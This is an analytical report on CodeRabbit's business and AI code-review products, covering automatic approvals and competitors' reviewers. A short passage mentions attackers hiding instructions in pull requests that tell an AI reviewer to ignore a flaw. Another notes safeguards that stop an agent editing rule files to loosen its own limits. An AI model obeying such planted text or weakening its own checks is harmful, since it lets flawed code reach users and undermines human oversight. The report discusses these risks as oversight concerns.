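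### Is CodeRabbit worth half of its market?

CodeRabbit's $1.5 billion valuation is roughly half the size of the global market for code review services, which the research firm 360iResearch estimates at about $3.04 billion in 2026. The Next Web called this comparison "the awkward number".

Market size is what customers spend in one year, while a valuation is what investors will pay for a share of a company's profits in all future years. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of one house with a year's rent for the whole street. The right figure to compare with market size is CodeRabbit's annual revenue of $50 million, which is about 1.6% of the $3.04 billion market.

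The size of the market is also unclear. The Business Research Company's *Generative Code Review Global Market Report 2026* puts AI-based code review alone at $2.82 billion in 2026, growing to $8.73 billion by 2030. *Global Code Review Tool Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* forecasts only $2.68 billion by 2032 for code review tools of every kind. Its growth rate of 5.7% a year implies about $1.9 billion in 2026, which is less than the first report's figure for AI-based review alone. MarketPublishers' *Code Review Tools Global Market Insights 2025* gives a range of $4 billion to $14 billion for 2025.

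The high estimates of the AI review market are difficult to reconcile with CodeRabbit's size. Gill calls CodeRabbit the most widely installed AI app of its kind on GitHub, yet it would have less than 2% of a $2.82 billion market. Those estimates must include many products that few buyers would consider alternatives to CodeRabbit.

The Next Web is right on the larger point that the price makes little sense if CodeRabbit remains one modest developer tool among many. 360iResearch's forecast of $4.79 billion for 2032 implies market growth of only about 8% a year, so the company would have to take business from competitors or sell something new. Security is the obvious candidate. MarketsandMarkets' *Application Security Industry Size* puts spending on application security (protecting programs from attack) at $13.63 billion in 2026 and $23.45 billion by 2031.

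### How fast CodeRabbit has to grow

The growth needed to justify the price depends on the return investors want. A reasonable goal for such a risky investment is to triple their money in five years, or about 25% a year. To meet it, CodeRabbit would have to be worth $4.5 billion in 2031. By then it will presumably be growing more slowly, so buyers will pay a lower multiple of ARR than in 2026.

| Valuation as a multiple of ARR in 2031 | ARR needed for a value of $4.5 billion | Growth needed each year from $50 million |
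|---|---|---|
| 15 | $300 million | 43% |
| 10 | $450 million | 55% |
| 6 | $750 million | 72% |

At ten times ARR, CodeRabbit would need to become nine times as large. It would need $150 million of ARR at that multiple just to keep its current $1.5 billion valuation. If it sells more shares along the way, each investor will own a smaller part of the company, so the targets will be higher.

Growth of 55% a year would be a slowdown for CodeRabbit, which has just grown fivefold, but it has to average that rate for five years. If ARR doubled in the first year, for instance, and then rose by 70%, 50%, 35% and 25%, it would end at about $430 million, just short of the target. ARR rose from $40 million in April to $50 million in August, a pace that would nearly double it in a year, so on those figures CodeRabbit is roughly on such a path, with little margin.

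*CodeRabbit vs. GitHub*, Asplund's article for Sacra, gives figures for other companies that show how unusual this would be. Snyk, the security company from which Gill borrowed the strategy of giving open-source projects free access, had ARR of $326 million in February 2026 and was growing by only 7% a year. CodeRabbit would have to become larger than Snyk while still growing much faster. Endor Labs, a newer security company, more than doubled its ARR in 2025, but only to $15 million. Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, had reached annualized revenue of $2 billion by February 2026. This shows that companies will spend heavily on AI tools for their developers, although Cursor earned its revenue mainly by helping people write code.

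ARR of $450 million would be about a tenth of the code review market that 360iResearch forecasts for 2031, which is ambitious but possible for a leading company. Reaching it would take about 1.6 million developers on the Essentials plan, 780,000 on Team or 420,000 on Advanced. CodeRabbit had around 170,000 paying developers in August 2026, if all of them paid the annual Essentials price. Moving existing customers to more expensive plans would help a great deal, because Advanced brings in nearly four times as much per developer as Essentials.

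Under this system, a team of ten that uses agents to open five times as many pull requests still pays for ten developers, while CodeRabbit has five times as much to review. Extra usage within the plan's limits adds to CodeRabbit's costs but not its revenue, though Sacra argues that the pricing lets usage expand naturally as agents generate more code. Revenue rises when more people start opening pull requests, as Gill expects designers and marketers to do, or when a team pays for extra reviews.

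CodeRabbit began charging for extra reviews in April 2026. CodeRabbit's *Your plan has a limit. Your sprint doesn't have to* (2026) presented the option as a way to get through unusually busy weeks without moving to a more expensive plan. The company charges 25 cents per file beyond the limit, so a review of ten files costs $2.50, about five times what the average review brings in. If agents keep producing more code, this is the part of the business that could grow with it.

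Customers may not accept such bills for long. CodeRabbit advises teams that hit the limit unintentionally to cut back on automatic reviews before relying on paid extras. Gill told Hoffman that developers already buy several coding-agent subscriptions at $100 or $200 a month each, and that larger companies worry about what they get for the money. $24 for a reviewer is a small expense next to those subscriptions, but a team whose agents exceeded the limit by 100 ten-file reviews in a month would owe another $250.

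## August to November 2026: CodeRabbit adds ranking, explanation and security scanning

When CodeRabbit announced the Series C, it named its wider product Agentic Change Management, which adds three tools to the existing reviewer. Triage ranks open pull requests, Change Stack explains large ones, and CodeRabbit Security scans code already merged. Only Triage was new on 12 August, when Gill and Singh introduced all three as new. CodeRabbit's changelog dates the security scanner to 9 July and lists Change Stack in early access on Microsoft's Azure DevOps by 29 June.

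### Code that exists before anyone has decided to want it

When code was expensive to write, teams decided what to build before building it. Somebody wrote a ticket, colleagues argued about whether it deserved two weeks of an engineer's time, and many tickets went no further. Gill and Singh argue that AI reverses this order. A customer complaint or an alert from a running system can now become a finished code change before anyone has discussed it. The backlog therefore moves from tickets to pull requests, and the team plans by deciding which of those changes it wants.

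They put this under the heading "Issue tracking is dead". According to *The Death of the Ticket*, Karri Saarinen, chief executive of the issue-tracker company Linear, had used the same slogan earlier in 2026 when announcing Linear's move into managing AI agents. Linear also reported that agents were creating up to a quarter of new issues in its business customers' workspaces. That suggests issue tracking is continuing, with agents taking over some of the work.

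CodeRabbit's own tools also still rely on tickets. Triage ranks pull requests partly by the priority of any linked issue in Jira or Linear. In September, CodeRabbit let customers design a template for the Jira issues its software creates.

A named customer that had dropped Jira and now planned its work in pull requests would be good evidence for the slogan, but Gill and Singh don't offer one. A rising share of merged pull requests with no linked issue would be weaker evidence, because many teams never linked their issues properly.

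The narrower claim, that code is often written before anyone has decided whether they want it, is much easier to believe. CodeRabbit itself, for example, has a backlog of more than 1,000 open pull requests. Gubitosa (2026) writes in *The three hidden attention taxes derailing the agentic SDLC*, a CodeRabbit blog post, that roughly two in three AI-written pull requests are never merged. He gives no source, but the figure is close to the 59% that Qi and colleagues found in five projects.

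A pull request isn't necessarily a good place to plan. A team can try working code before deciding, but rejecting a pull request properly means finding out what it does, while a manager can reject a one-sentence ticket in seconds. In the GitButler case, an agent wrote 175 lines that duplicated something the program already had. Asking first would have saved everyone work, even though the code took almost no effort to produce.

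### Three pull requests in Triage

Most lists of pull requests are sorted by arrival time, which has little to do with importance. At launch, Gill and Singh said Triage would score changes by value, urgency, risk, dependencies, readiness and the fit of available reviewers, then send important changes to people and low-risk ones to automated workflows.

Each open pull request gets a card. According to CodeRabbit's *Cards and signals*, the card includes a priority from P0 (highest) to P3, a short reason for that priority and a single next action. Users can also display the estimated risk, the effort a review would take and the "blast radius", which is how far the effects of the change reach.

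Suppose the team that runs the login service opens Triage one morning and finds three pull requests.

One is the fix for expired refresh tokens. It adds a single line, but the linked Jira issue is marked urgent and two other pull requests can't go ahead without it. Triage would probably make it P0 or P1, since the ranking depends on the severity of the problem, the priority of the linked issue and how much other work is blocked. A failing test would change only the next action, from "Review" to "Fix CI" (repair the automated checks), and not the urgency. Triage would first suggest the official owner of the login code as reviewer, if there is one, and then people who had recently worked on that code.

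Another comes from a coding agent asked to tidy up a settings file. It deletes 12 lines that nothing seems to use. It has no linked issue, no other work depends on it, and all the tests pass. Triage would probably rate it P3, low risk and suitable for a quick review, and once it was approved the next action would be "Merge".

The last pull request is an agent's 1,800-line addition to how the service stores user profiles. It is five weeks old and conflicts with the main codebase, and a colleague has since merged a simpler version. Triage would list it as a candidate for closing. A person who agrees has to write a comment, which Triage posts under their name before closing the pull request. Since 28 September, administrators have also been able to set a rule that posts a notice on stale pull requests and closes them after 24 hours unless there is new activity.

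The ranking depends on the quality of the records it uses. If nobody had linked the urgent Jira issue to the token fix, the fix might have ranked much lower. Anyone with a paid seat can correct a priority by hand, and CodeRabbit keeps a history of who changed it and why.

The risk label can be out of date, which is a more worrying weakness. When somebody adds a commit, Triage hides the severity and blast radius until CodeRabbit has reviewed the new code, but it keeps showing the old risk level. CodeRabbit reasons that risk describes the change as a whole. But if the agent tidying the settings file then rewrote the login function in the same pull request, the card could still show "Low risk" until the next review.

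### Change Stack and the order of reading

GitHub shows a pull request as a list of files. A change to login might touch a web page, a settings file, a database and a test, and the list doesn't group them. Gubitosa estimates that a reviewer can spend half an hour or more working out how the pieces of a complex change fit together before judging any of them.

Change Stack sorts the same edits into groups, which CodeRabbit calls cohorts, and arranges them in layers for review in a logical order. Each group has a summary of particular lines, and some have a diagram. An overview ranks the items that need attention from p1 to p4, although CodeRabbit doesn't disclose how it assigns the ranks.

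This could help with the kind of agent-written change that Qi and colleagues described, which makes a small edit in each of several files. A reviewer who saw all five GitButler edits under a label like "stores user details for 30 seconds" would be more likely to ask whether the program already did that.

A reviewer may check the explanation instead of the code. A model's summary of a change can be clear and plausible but wrong, and the reviewer will then go through the layers expecting to find what it describes. Change Stack attaches its explanations to specific lines, so a careful reader can compare them with the code. Gill and Singh promise that people will understand a huge change "in minutes", but they cite no test of whether those people catch as many bugs as before. One fairly easy test would be to show the same faulty pull requests to some reviewers in Change Stack and to others in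 GitHub.

### When a low-risk change isn't

Letting a change through without a human reader takes two CodeRabbit features, and customers have to turn on both.

Automatic Approvals lets CodeRabbit approve a pull request when it has reviewed the latest commit, all its important comments are resolved, and the team's required checks pass. CodeRabbit says this approval counts towards the number that GitHub requires before a merge. A separate Triage rule, "Merge low-risk changes", merges matching pull requests once GitHub permits it. If a project requires one approval and CodeRabbit supplies it, a change can go from a coding agent to the main codebase without anyone reading it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced optional approvals by its own AI reviewer, while GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a planned risk level that would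 only inform people.

Suppose one of the 12 deleted settings was the maximum age of a refresh token. Nothing in that project uses it, but the phone app's server, in another repository, does. CodeRabbit could find the connection if somebody had linked the two repositories, but automatic linking is off by default. No test uses an old token, so no test fails and the rule merges the change. The phone app's server then stops enforcing an age limit, and tokens stolen last year work again.

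Customers can make this less likely by setting the highest risk level that CodeRabbit may approve, in which case the rating has to cover the latest commit. They can also exclude certain folders or describe in ordinary language what is dangerous in their codebase. CodeRabbit gives the example of treating database migrations and billing changes as high risk, and changes only to documentation or tests as low risk. A team that had listed "anything in the settings file" as high risk would have left the deletion for a person to review.

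But if the team sets no risk limit, CodeRabbit can approve any change in which it finds no blocking problem. CodeRabbit's reviewer missed nearly four in ten known bugs in its own tests, so a lack of findings isn't much protection for a high-risk change. By default, a developer who opens a pull request can also tell CodeRabbit to approve it, and without a risk limit this can work even before CodeRabbit has finished reviewing the latest commit. Developers could use this to approve their own work under CodeRabbit's name. Administrators can turn off that option, and any team that relies on these approvals probably should.

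It's unclear who is responsible for the deleted setting. When a person clicks "Merge" in Triage, the merge runs under that person's account. When a rule merges the change, the merge runs through the organisation's CodeRabbit integration, so GitHub presumably records it under an app. The administrator who turned on the rule never saw the change, and the developer who gave the agent its task may not have read it either.

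CodeRabbit's published view is hard to reconcile with automatic approval. CodeRabbit's *The pull request outlived its obituaries and got a bigger job* (2026) argues that "an agent can't answer for anything", so an approval has to mean that a person understood the change and agreed to own the result. An automatic approval doesn't mean either of these things, yet the same article recommends automated paths for routine changes. The two positions are compatible only if a person takes responsibility for the whole category of changes in advance, and a team that wants this should name that person in writing.

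### What happened at companies that tried it

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial, in which Meta's RADAR system reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes needed undoing a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

Meta gave RADAR only changes that already looked safe, and these would cause fewer incidents even if nobody reviewed them, so the lower rates don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. A fair comparison would need equally safe changes that people had reviewed. The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge itself. If all the undone changes were ones it did merge, the rate for those would be about half that of other changes, not a third.

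In automation's favour, experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

RADAR also has far more safeguards than a single risk score. A model trained on past incidents estimates the risk of each change. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% would be among the changes that weren't flagged, so RADAR adds a language model, which must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a known safe category.

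One of the main sources of automated changes for RADAR is an AI agent that follows reusable sets of instructions, such as "remove dead code". To qualify, each set needs 60 days without a production incident, and it has a daily limit on merges. Meta permanently blocks some sets that have caused incidents. After RADAR approves an automated change, people have some time to reject it before it merges. By default, RADAR considers only the safest 5% of human-written changes. CodeRabbit's customers can build some of these safeguards from its settings, but they would have to know to do it.

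Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports a smaller trial, in which 671 low-risk pull requests skipped human review and the company had to undo none of them. With a sample that small, the true share that would need undoing could still be as high as 0.6%. Vercel also used its own AI product to approve the pull requests. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases now get automatic approval with no human reviewer.

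All of these companies count changes that somebody noticed and undid. The deleted token limit wouldn't be counted until someone discovered it, possibly after an attack. A team can get some warning by testing the risk score before relying on it. The documentation for cubic, a competing AI reviewer, describes a "shadow mode" in which the software decides what it would have approved while people review changes as usual. If the reviewers find serious problems in changes the software would have approved, the score isn't ready.

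### The case for ending mandatory human review

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, wants to go much further. In *The End of Code Review*, he argues that coding agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, including teaching people about the code, more cheaply than human reviewers.

He calls having agents write code and people review it a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error that is hard for a person to spot in a diff. The reviewer sees passing tests and approves. The review has then delayed the work without providing real assurance, and the delay grows as the agents get faster. He proposes that an independent agent review the code, while people see a summary and step in when the agents are unsure or the stakes are high.

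The point about rubber-stamping is strong because overloaded reviewers were approving changes with "LGTM" before agents existed. Meta's incident review also suggests that human reviewers miss a lot even when they pay attention. Comparing AI review with an ideal colleague who reads every line would therefore be a mistake.

His evidence that agents are already better is weaker. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported bugs, not whether they can find unreported ones. He calls agents' reviews "deterministic", but Gill says that two CodeRabbit reviews of the same change would differ. He cites Sadowski and colleagues for the claim that developers spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, but the median they reported at Google works out at about 6.5%. The main evidence for his central claim would be a direct comparison of agents and human reviewers on known bugs,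 which he lists as research still to be done.

Monperrus takes up several objections himself. One is that AI reviewers may share blind spots with each other and with the agents that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 40% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of bugs get past both:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

If both reviewers miss the same 40% of bugs, the second catches nothing the first missed. Monperrus recommends several agents built on different models, which helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

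The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far they do. The four AI reviewers passed 32.1%, 24.8%, 23.1% and 20.1% of the tests. If their failures had been unrelated, at least one of them should have passed about 69%:

1 − (0.679 × 0.752 × 0.769 × 0.799) ≈ 0.69

Together they passed only 41.5%. Their failures overlapped partly because some tests required one particular fix and were hard for any reviewer. Even so, adding a second or third AI reviewer would have helped much less than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests.

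Attackers can also hide instructions in a pull request, in a comment or other text, telling the AI reviewer to ignore a flaw. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this problem and that it doesn't exist with human reviewers. This risk matters most for open-source projects, which accept code from strangers.

He points out that automated checks already block faulty releases without a named person being accountable for each verdict. But those checks mostly stop changes. A person has usually still had to accept the ones that pass, and he wants to automate that final decision.

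The loss of understanding may be the hardest objection to answer, because the harm appears slowly. The software engineer Addy Osmani quotes Greg Foster of Graphite, which makes code review tools, as saying that shipping code no other human has read or understood is "a huge risk". Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, adds that senior engineers used reviews to object to designs that worked but would cause trouble later. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any piece of code on request, and that teams can use pair programming and design discussions for the rest. But people need to know what to ask, and reading a colleague's change teaches reviewers about parts of the program they had no reason to ask about.

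Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. His position is fairly close to CodeRabbit's, and both depend on correctly identifying which changes need human review. The results from Meta and Vercel support skipping that review for narrow types of change with a good record, but not his view that agents' approval is enough for "the vast majority of commits", which he takes to include new features and bug fixes.

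### Scanning code after the merge

Safe code can become unsafe without anybody editing it. A researcher may discover a flaw in an outside library, or a new service may start calling an old function in a way its author never expected. CodeRabbit claims that attackers using language models can now exploit a newly published flaw in less than a day.

CodeRabbit Security scans whole repositories for flaws in the customer's own code, outside libraries with known flaws, and leaked secrets such as passwords. Scans run on request or on a schedule. It can test whether a leaked password still works, and search old versions of the code for secrets deleted from the current one. The most thorough scan of the customer's own code is called a Deep Scan.

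CodeRabbit also estimates whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which helps a team decide what to fix first. For example, the flaw in the login function that accepts expired tokens is directly reachable if a public web address passes tokens straight to the function. It is conditionally reachable if this happens only when an administrator has turned on an old login method. If nothing calls the function any more, an attacker is unlikely to reach the flaw, and the team can fix it later or delete the function. A finding can include the path outside data takes from where it enters the program to where it does harm, so a developer can check each step.

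Until October this mainly meant reasoning about the code. On 23 October CodeRabbit added runtime verification, which gives instructions for reproducing the flaw in a test environment. CodeRabbit can also follow the instructions itself and save the evidence. For the login function, that would mean presenting an expired token and seeing whether a session starts, which is much better evidence than a search of the code. Proposed fixes arrive as pull requests, so a successful scan also lengthens the review queue.

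In November CodeRabbit offered $1 million worth of free Deep Scans, with up to $5,000 for each organisation, enough for 200 organisations if each used the full amount. The company also said it had found more than 8,000 serious vulnerabilities at 600 organisations in 30 days.

That is an average of about 13 per organisation, although a few large, neglected codebases could account for most of them. The total doesn't show how many of the findings were real. CodeRabbit's review comments include many false positives, so its security findings may too. The most useful additional figure would be the number of findings that runtime verification had reproduced, followed by the number that customers had fixed.

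The count also doesn't measure how quickly new flaws are appearing. A first scan turns up mistakes that may have been in the code for ten years, so most of the 8,000 findings in 30 days could be old mistakes made by people. It doesn't show how many flaws the scans missed, or how many a cheaper scanner would have found. To learn that, somebody would have to run several scanners on the same code with known vulnerabilities, as researchers have begun to do for AI reviewers.

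## March to December 2026: Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor sell code review too

CodeRabbit competes with several companies it also depends on. Anthropic supplies some of the models it uses to review code, and GitHub runs the site where many of its comments appear. Both sell AI reviewers, as do OpenAI and Cursor, and all four make coding agents. A customer can therefore use the same company's tools to write and review code, which CodeRabbit argues is a mistake.

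### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic launched Code Review on 9 March 2026 as a research preview for Team and Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives much the same reason for the product as Gill gives for CodeRabbit. Code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year, and many pull requests were being skimmed rather than read properly.

When a pull request opens, several agents read it at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. On the login function, one might look for logic errors and another for security flaws. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against what the code does, to discard false positives. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them on the relevant lines. A large change gets more agents than a small one. The average review takes about 20 minutes,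 although *Anthropic’s code review push looks useful* (claudenews, 2026), an October commentary, gives six to ten.

By default, Anthropic's reviewer looks for bugs that would break a running product and ignores formatting and missing tests, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*. Teams can change this in a file called `REVIEW.md`. For example, they can cap minor comments at five per review or require the reviewer to cite a line of code for every claim about how the program behaves.

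Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its own services that looked routine but would have broken authentication. The reviewer marked it critical, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it alone. At TrueNAS, which makes storage software, the reviewer found an older bug, next to the code under review, that silently wiped stored encryption keys whenever the system synchronised.

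Anthropic bills each review by the tokens it uses, and the average review costs $15 to $25. CodeRabbit takes in about 48 cents per review. For a team of ten that opens 200 pull requests a month and has each one reviewed once, Anthropic would charge $3,000 to $5,000 and CodeRabbit's Essentials plan would cost $240. Teams can also order a new Anthropic review after every push, which multiplies the bill by the number of pushes.

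A $20 review can still be good value. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, $20 pays for 12 minutes, and one serious bug can easily take a day to clean up. But in March, Code Review couldn't approve anything, so a team that wanted a person to approve every change paid for the AI review on top of the person's time. The price looks much lower if the AI review replaces the human one, and Anthropic began selling that kind of review in November.

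### Under 1% of findings marked incorrect

Anthropic's figures from its own use of Code Review look far better than the results from open-source projects. Before Anthropic used the tool, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 24.4% of the CodeRabbit comments that developers answered were false positives.

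Most of that gap comes from the denominators. Anthropic's figure is a share of all findings, so a wrong finding that nobody bothered to mark doesn't count against the reviewer. Lin and colleagues divided by the 31,073 comments that got a reply. Dividing their 7,570 false positives by all 332,693 comments gives a much lower rate:

7,570 / 332,693 ≈ 0.023

CodeRabbit's rate from 2023 to 2025 was about 2.3% when counted roughly as Anthropic counts. Claude's reviewer may well be more accurate, but the fair comparison is of 1% with 2%, rather than 1% with 24%. Even this comparison assumes that engineers at Anthropic and volunteers on GitHub are equally likely to report a bad comment.

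The rise from 16% to 54% shows that pull requests now get more comments, but not that the comments are better. A reviewer that posted a serious-sounding but wrong warning on every pull request would score 100%. The figure also depends on the size of the changes. Code Review found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but in only 31% of those with fewer than 50.

Anthropic's engineers are also unusual users because they work on private code, much of it written by Claude, and can complain directly to the people who built the reviewer. An open-source maintainer, by contrast, may be using the reviewer's default settings to check a stranger's first contribution. The nearest outside figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that revisions based on Claude Code's comments passed 32.1% of their tests. That figure measures whether Claude Code noticed the same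 problems as human reviewers, so it can't confirm or refute the 1%.

Anthropic later published figures on what happened after the merge. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, report that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts still rose by a fifth:

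2 × 0.6 = 1.2

That is a good result for twice as many changes, but it can't all be credited to the AI reviewer. Claude tests its work before opening a pull request, and the changes later go through a separate security review, a final round of automated checks and a gradual release to users. Any of these steps, or better models, could also have reduced the share of changes that were reverted.

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and also reviews it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At $15 to $25 per round, fifty rounds would cost a customer $750 to $1,250.

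### What Claude Ship may approve and merge

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which adds two agents to Code Review. PR Steward repairs pull requests, and Claude Approvals decides whether a change meets the team's conditions for approval. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes both as beta versions.

Suppose Code Review warns that the login function accepts expired tokens. PR Steward can add the missing check and work on any test that the new line breaks. It also resolves conflicts with other people's changes. Whenever it pushes a fix, it leaves a note listing its edits and how to reverse them, and a developer can stop it by writing `@claude stop`. It also acts on comments from other companies' review tools, so a team could keep CodeRabbit as its reviewer and have Claude make the corrections.

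Claude Approvals follows a policy the team writes in a file in its repository. The policy might let Claude approve corrections to documentation but require two people to approve anything that touches logins. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, teams can also choose whether the author counts as one of the required approvers. If an agent wrote the code and the developer who gave it the task counts, a change can meet a one-person rule without anybody else looking at it.

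PR Steward does not approve or merge pull requests. Claude Approvals can approve them, and a team can use GitHub's branch protection rules to require its decision before a merge. Developers can also type `/ship` in Claude Code to have Claude open a pull request in their name, review it and watch it for up to seven days. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that merging then depends on the developer's permissions and the repository's rules. An earlier feature offered optional automatic merging, according to Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*.

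So if a team's policy doesn't require human approval and its GitHub settings allow automatic merging, Claude could write a change, review it, correct it and approve it before it merges. Anthropic's team works partly this way. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether each one needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

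Anthropic has added some sensible limits. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that `/ship` won't commit pending changes to files that set rules, such as `REVIEW.md`, or to files whose names suggest they contain passwords. The limit on rule files makes it harder for an agent to loosen the rules it works under. Anthropic also advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode, in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, so the team can compare them with its reviewers' decisions.

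The launch announcement gives a low-risk example. A customer had misunderstood some documentation, Claude corrected the text, a documentation reviewer approved the change, and it merged that evening. A mistake would have confused a few readers. The example is weak evidence of how Claude Approvals would handle a change that deletes a security setting that looks unused.

Administrators can set monthly spending limits for Code Review and PR Steward, since the cost of both depends on use. Anthropic is also giving eligible Enterprise customers at least $10,000 in credits, to spend within 30 days of claiming them. That minimum pays for about 400 to 670 reviews at $15 to $25 each. CodeRabbit offered free security scans that month worth up to $5,000 per organisation.

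### GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI

GitHub may be a more dangerous competitor than Anthropic because its reviewer, Copilot code review, is part of its paid Copilot plans and appears on the same page as the pull request. A company that chooses CodeRabbit has to approve another supplier and let it read and change the company's code. A cautious security team might prefer not to do that after the flaw Kudelski Security found in CodeRabbit in January 2025.

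Copilot's reviewer isn't free with the subscription, however. Since 1 June 2026, GitHub has charged for reviews in two ways, according to *AI Code Review Cost Per Pull Request*, a guide from Codacy, which also sells code review. Customers use up AI credits for the tokens and a separate allowance of minutes for the machines that run the review. CodeRabbit's fixed price per developer is easier to predict, which may appeal to a manager whose agents have tripled the number of pull requests.

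Since September 2026, every GitHub Copilot review has assessed whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment is only advice by default, but an administrator can allow Copilot to approve changes itself. Companies can set this separately for each repository.

CodeRabbit depends on GitHub both for customers and to run its reviews. For a project hosted there, GitHub notifies CodeRabbit of pull requests, displays its comments and determines whether its approval counts. When GitHub went down for more than seven hours in August, those customers couldn't have used CodeRabbit normally even if its own servers were working. GitHub could also raise the cost of access or give its own reviewer a better place on the page. It has some reason not to, since outside tools make GitHub more useful and companies could move their code elsewhere. CodeRabbit also works with GitLab and Azure DevOps, although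 Microsoft owns both Azure DevOps and GitHub.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced in December 2025 that it was buying Graphite. Graphite's best-known product helps developers split a large change into a series of small pull requests that build on each other. It addresses the same problem as CodeRabbit's Change Stack, but has the author divide the work before review.

Cursor already had an AI reviewer called Bugbot. According to Codacy's *AI code review · billing model comparison*, Cursor stopped charging $40 per developer for Bugbot in 2026 and began charging by use, at an average of $1.00 to $1.50 per run. The team with 200 pull requests a month would pay $200 to $300, about the same as with CodeRabbit. If its agents opened 1,000, Bugbot would cost $1,000 to $1,500, while CodeRabbit would still cost $240 as long as the team stayed within CodeRabbit's limits.

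Cursor also offers Approval Agents, which approve changes that meet a team's conditions and send others to suitable reviewers. In its documentation, copied on Tech Dev Notes (2026), Cursor warns that these agents "do not replace a full code review". They do let teams ship code that no other human has read, which Greg Foster of Graphite, now owned by Cursor, had called a huge risk.

OpenAI's Codex can review pull requests on GitHub as well as write them. Its reviews count towards the usage included in a ChatGPT plan, so a team that already pays for Codex can try them without signing another contract.

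| Reviewer | Does its maker sell a coding agent? | Models that do the reviewing | Price | Can it approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review and Claude Ship | Yes | Claude | $15–25 per review on average | Yes, under the team's policy (beta) |
| GitHub's Copilot code review | Yes | A mix that GitHub chooses | AI credits plus machine time | Yes, off by default (preview) |
| Cursor's Bugbot | Yes | A mix that Cursor chooses | $1.00–1.50 per run on average | Through separate Approval Agents |
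| OpenAI's Codex | Yes | OpenAI's | Usage from a ChatGPT plan | Only commented when introduced in 2025 |
| CodeRabbit | Yes, though review is its main business | Mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's | $24–90 per developer per month, more for large companies | Yes, if the customer turns it on |

All of these tools can review code written by a person or another company's agent. They differ more clearly in price than in the ability to approve changes, which most of them gained in 2026.

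### Qodo and Greptile

CodeRabbit also competes with other companies that specialise in review. The Israeli company Qodo raised a $70 million Series B, about half the size of CodeRabbit's Series C. Qodo also created PR-Agent, the open-source reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested. Anyone can run PR-Agent and pay only for the model, which limits what a company can charge for a basic reviewer.

Investors valued Greptile at $180 million in 2025, less than an eighth of CodeRabbit's valuation in August 2026. The 2025 figure is a poor guide to Greptile's value by then, but Greptile was a much smaller company and its reviewer ranked above CodeRabbit's in Martian's July results. Building a good reviewer evidently isn't hard enough to keep competitors out. CodeRabbit's advantages are more likely its 17,000 customers and the salespeople it can now afford.

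Greptile can approve changes too. A team picks the highest risk level that Greptile can approve, and in its documentation the company recommends "Low" for documentation, tests, styling and small code changes. Greptile never approves a change it rates as critical, whereas CodeRabbit has no upper limit unless the customer sets one.

### The argument for an independent reviewer

CodeRabbit's answer to the makers of coding agents is that it doesn't depend on any one of them. Eisenstecken gave this as Atomico's reason to invest, and Gill makes the same case to customers. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

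1. A model that reviews its own code will miss the mistakes it made while writing it.
2. Companies use several coding agents and need one reviewer that works with all of them.
3. A company that sells a coding agent shouldn't grade that agent's work.
4. Companies should therefore buy review from somebody else.

Smaller sellers of review tools also make this argument. In *Anthropic Claude Code Review*, Sood raises a "self-review" problem with Anthropic's product on behalf of CodeAnt AI, which sells a competing tool for $24 per user.

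### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

A coding agent can miss its own mistake for two reasons. Suppose it writes a login function on the assumption that another part of the program rejects expired tokens. If it reviews the function in the same session, that assumption is still in its context, and it probably won't question it. In a new session, the same model has only the code and may notice that nothing checks the expiry time. But if the model is bad at spotting missing expiry checks, a new session won't help, and the team needs a different model or a person to review the code.

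Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates these two cases. Tsui gave 14 language models the same errors to correct, either in the model's own answer or in text from the user. The models often corrected an error from the user but missed the identical one in their own answer, with an average blind-spot rate of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the effect. The models therefore had the knowledge to find the errors but often failed to use it on their own answers.

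That result is a reason to review code in a separate session, but not a reason to buy the reviewer from a separate company. Anthropic has a second agent examine each change to Claude Code in a fresh context before the pull request opens. Any team can do the same with the coding agent it already has.

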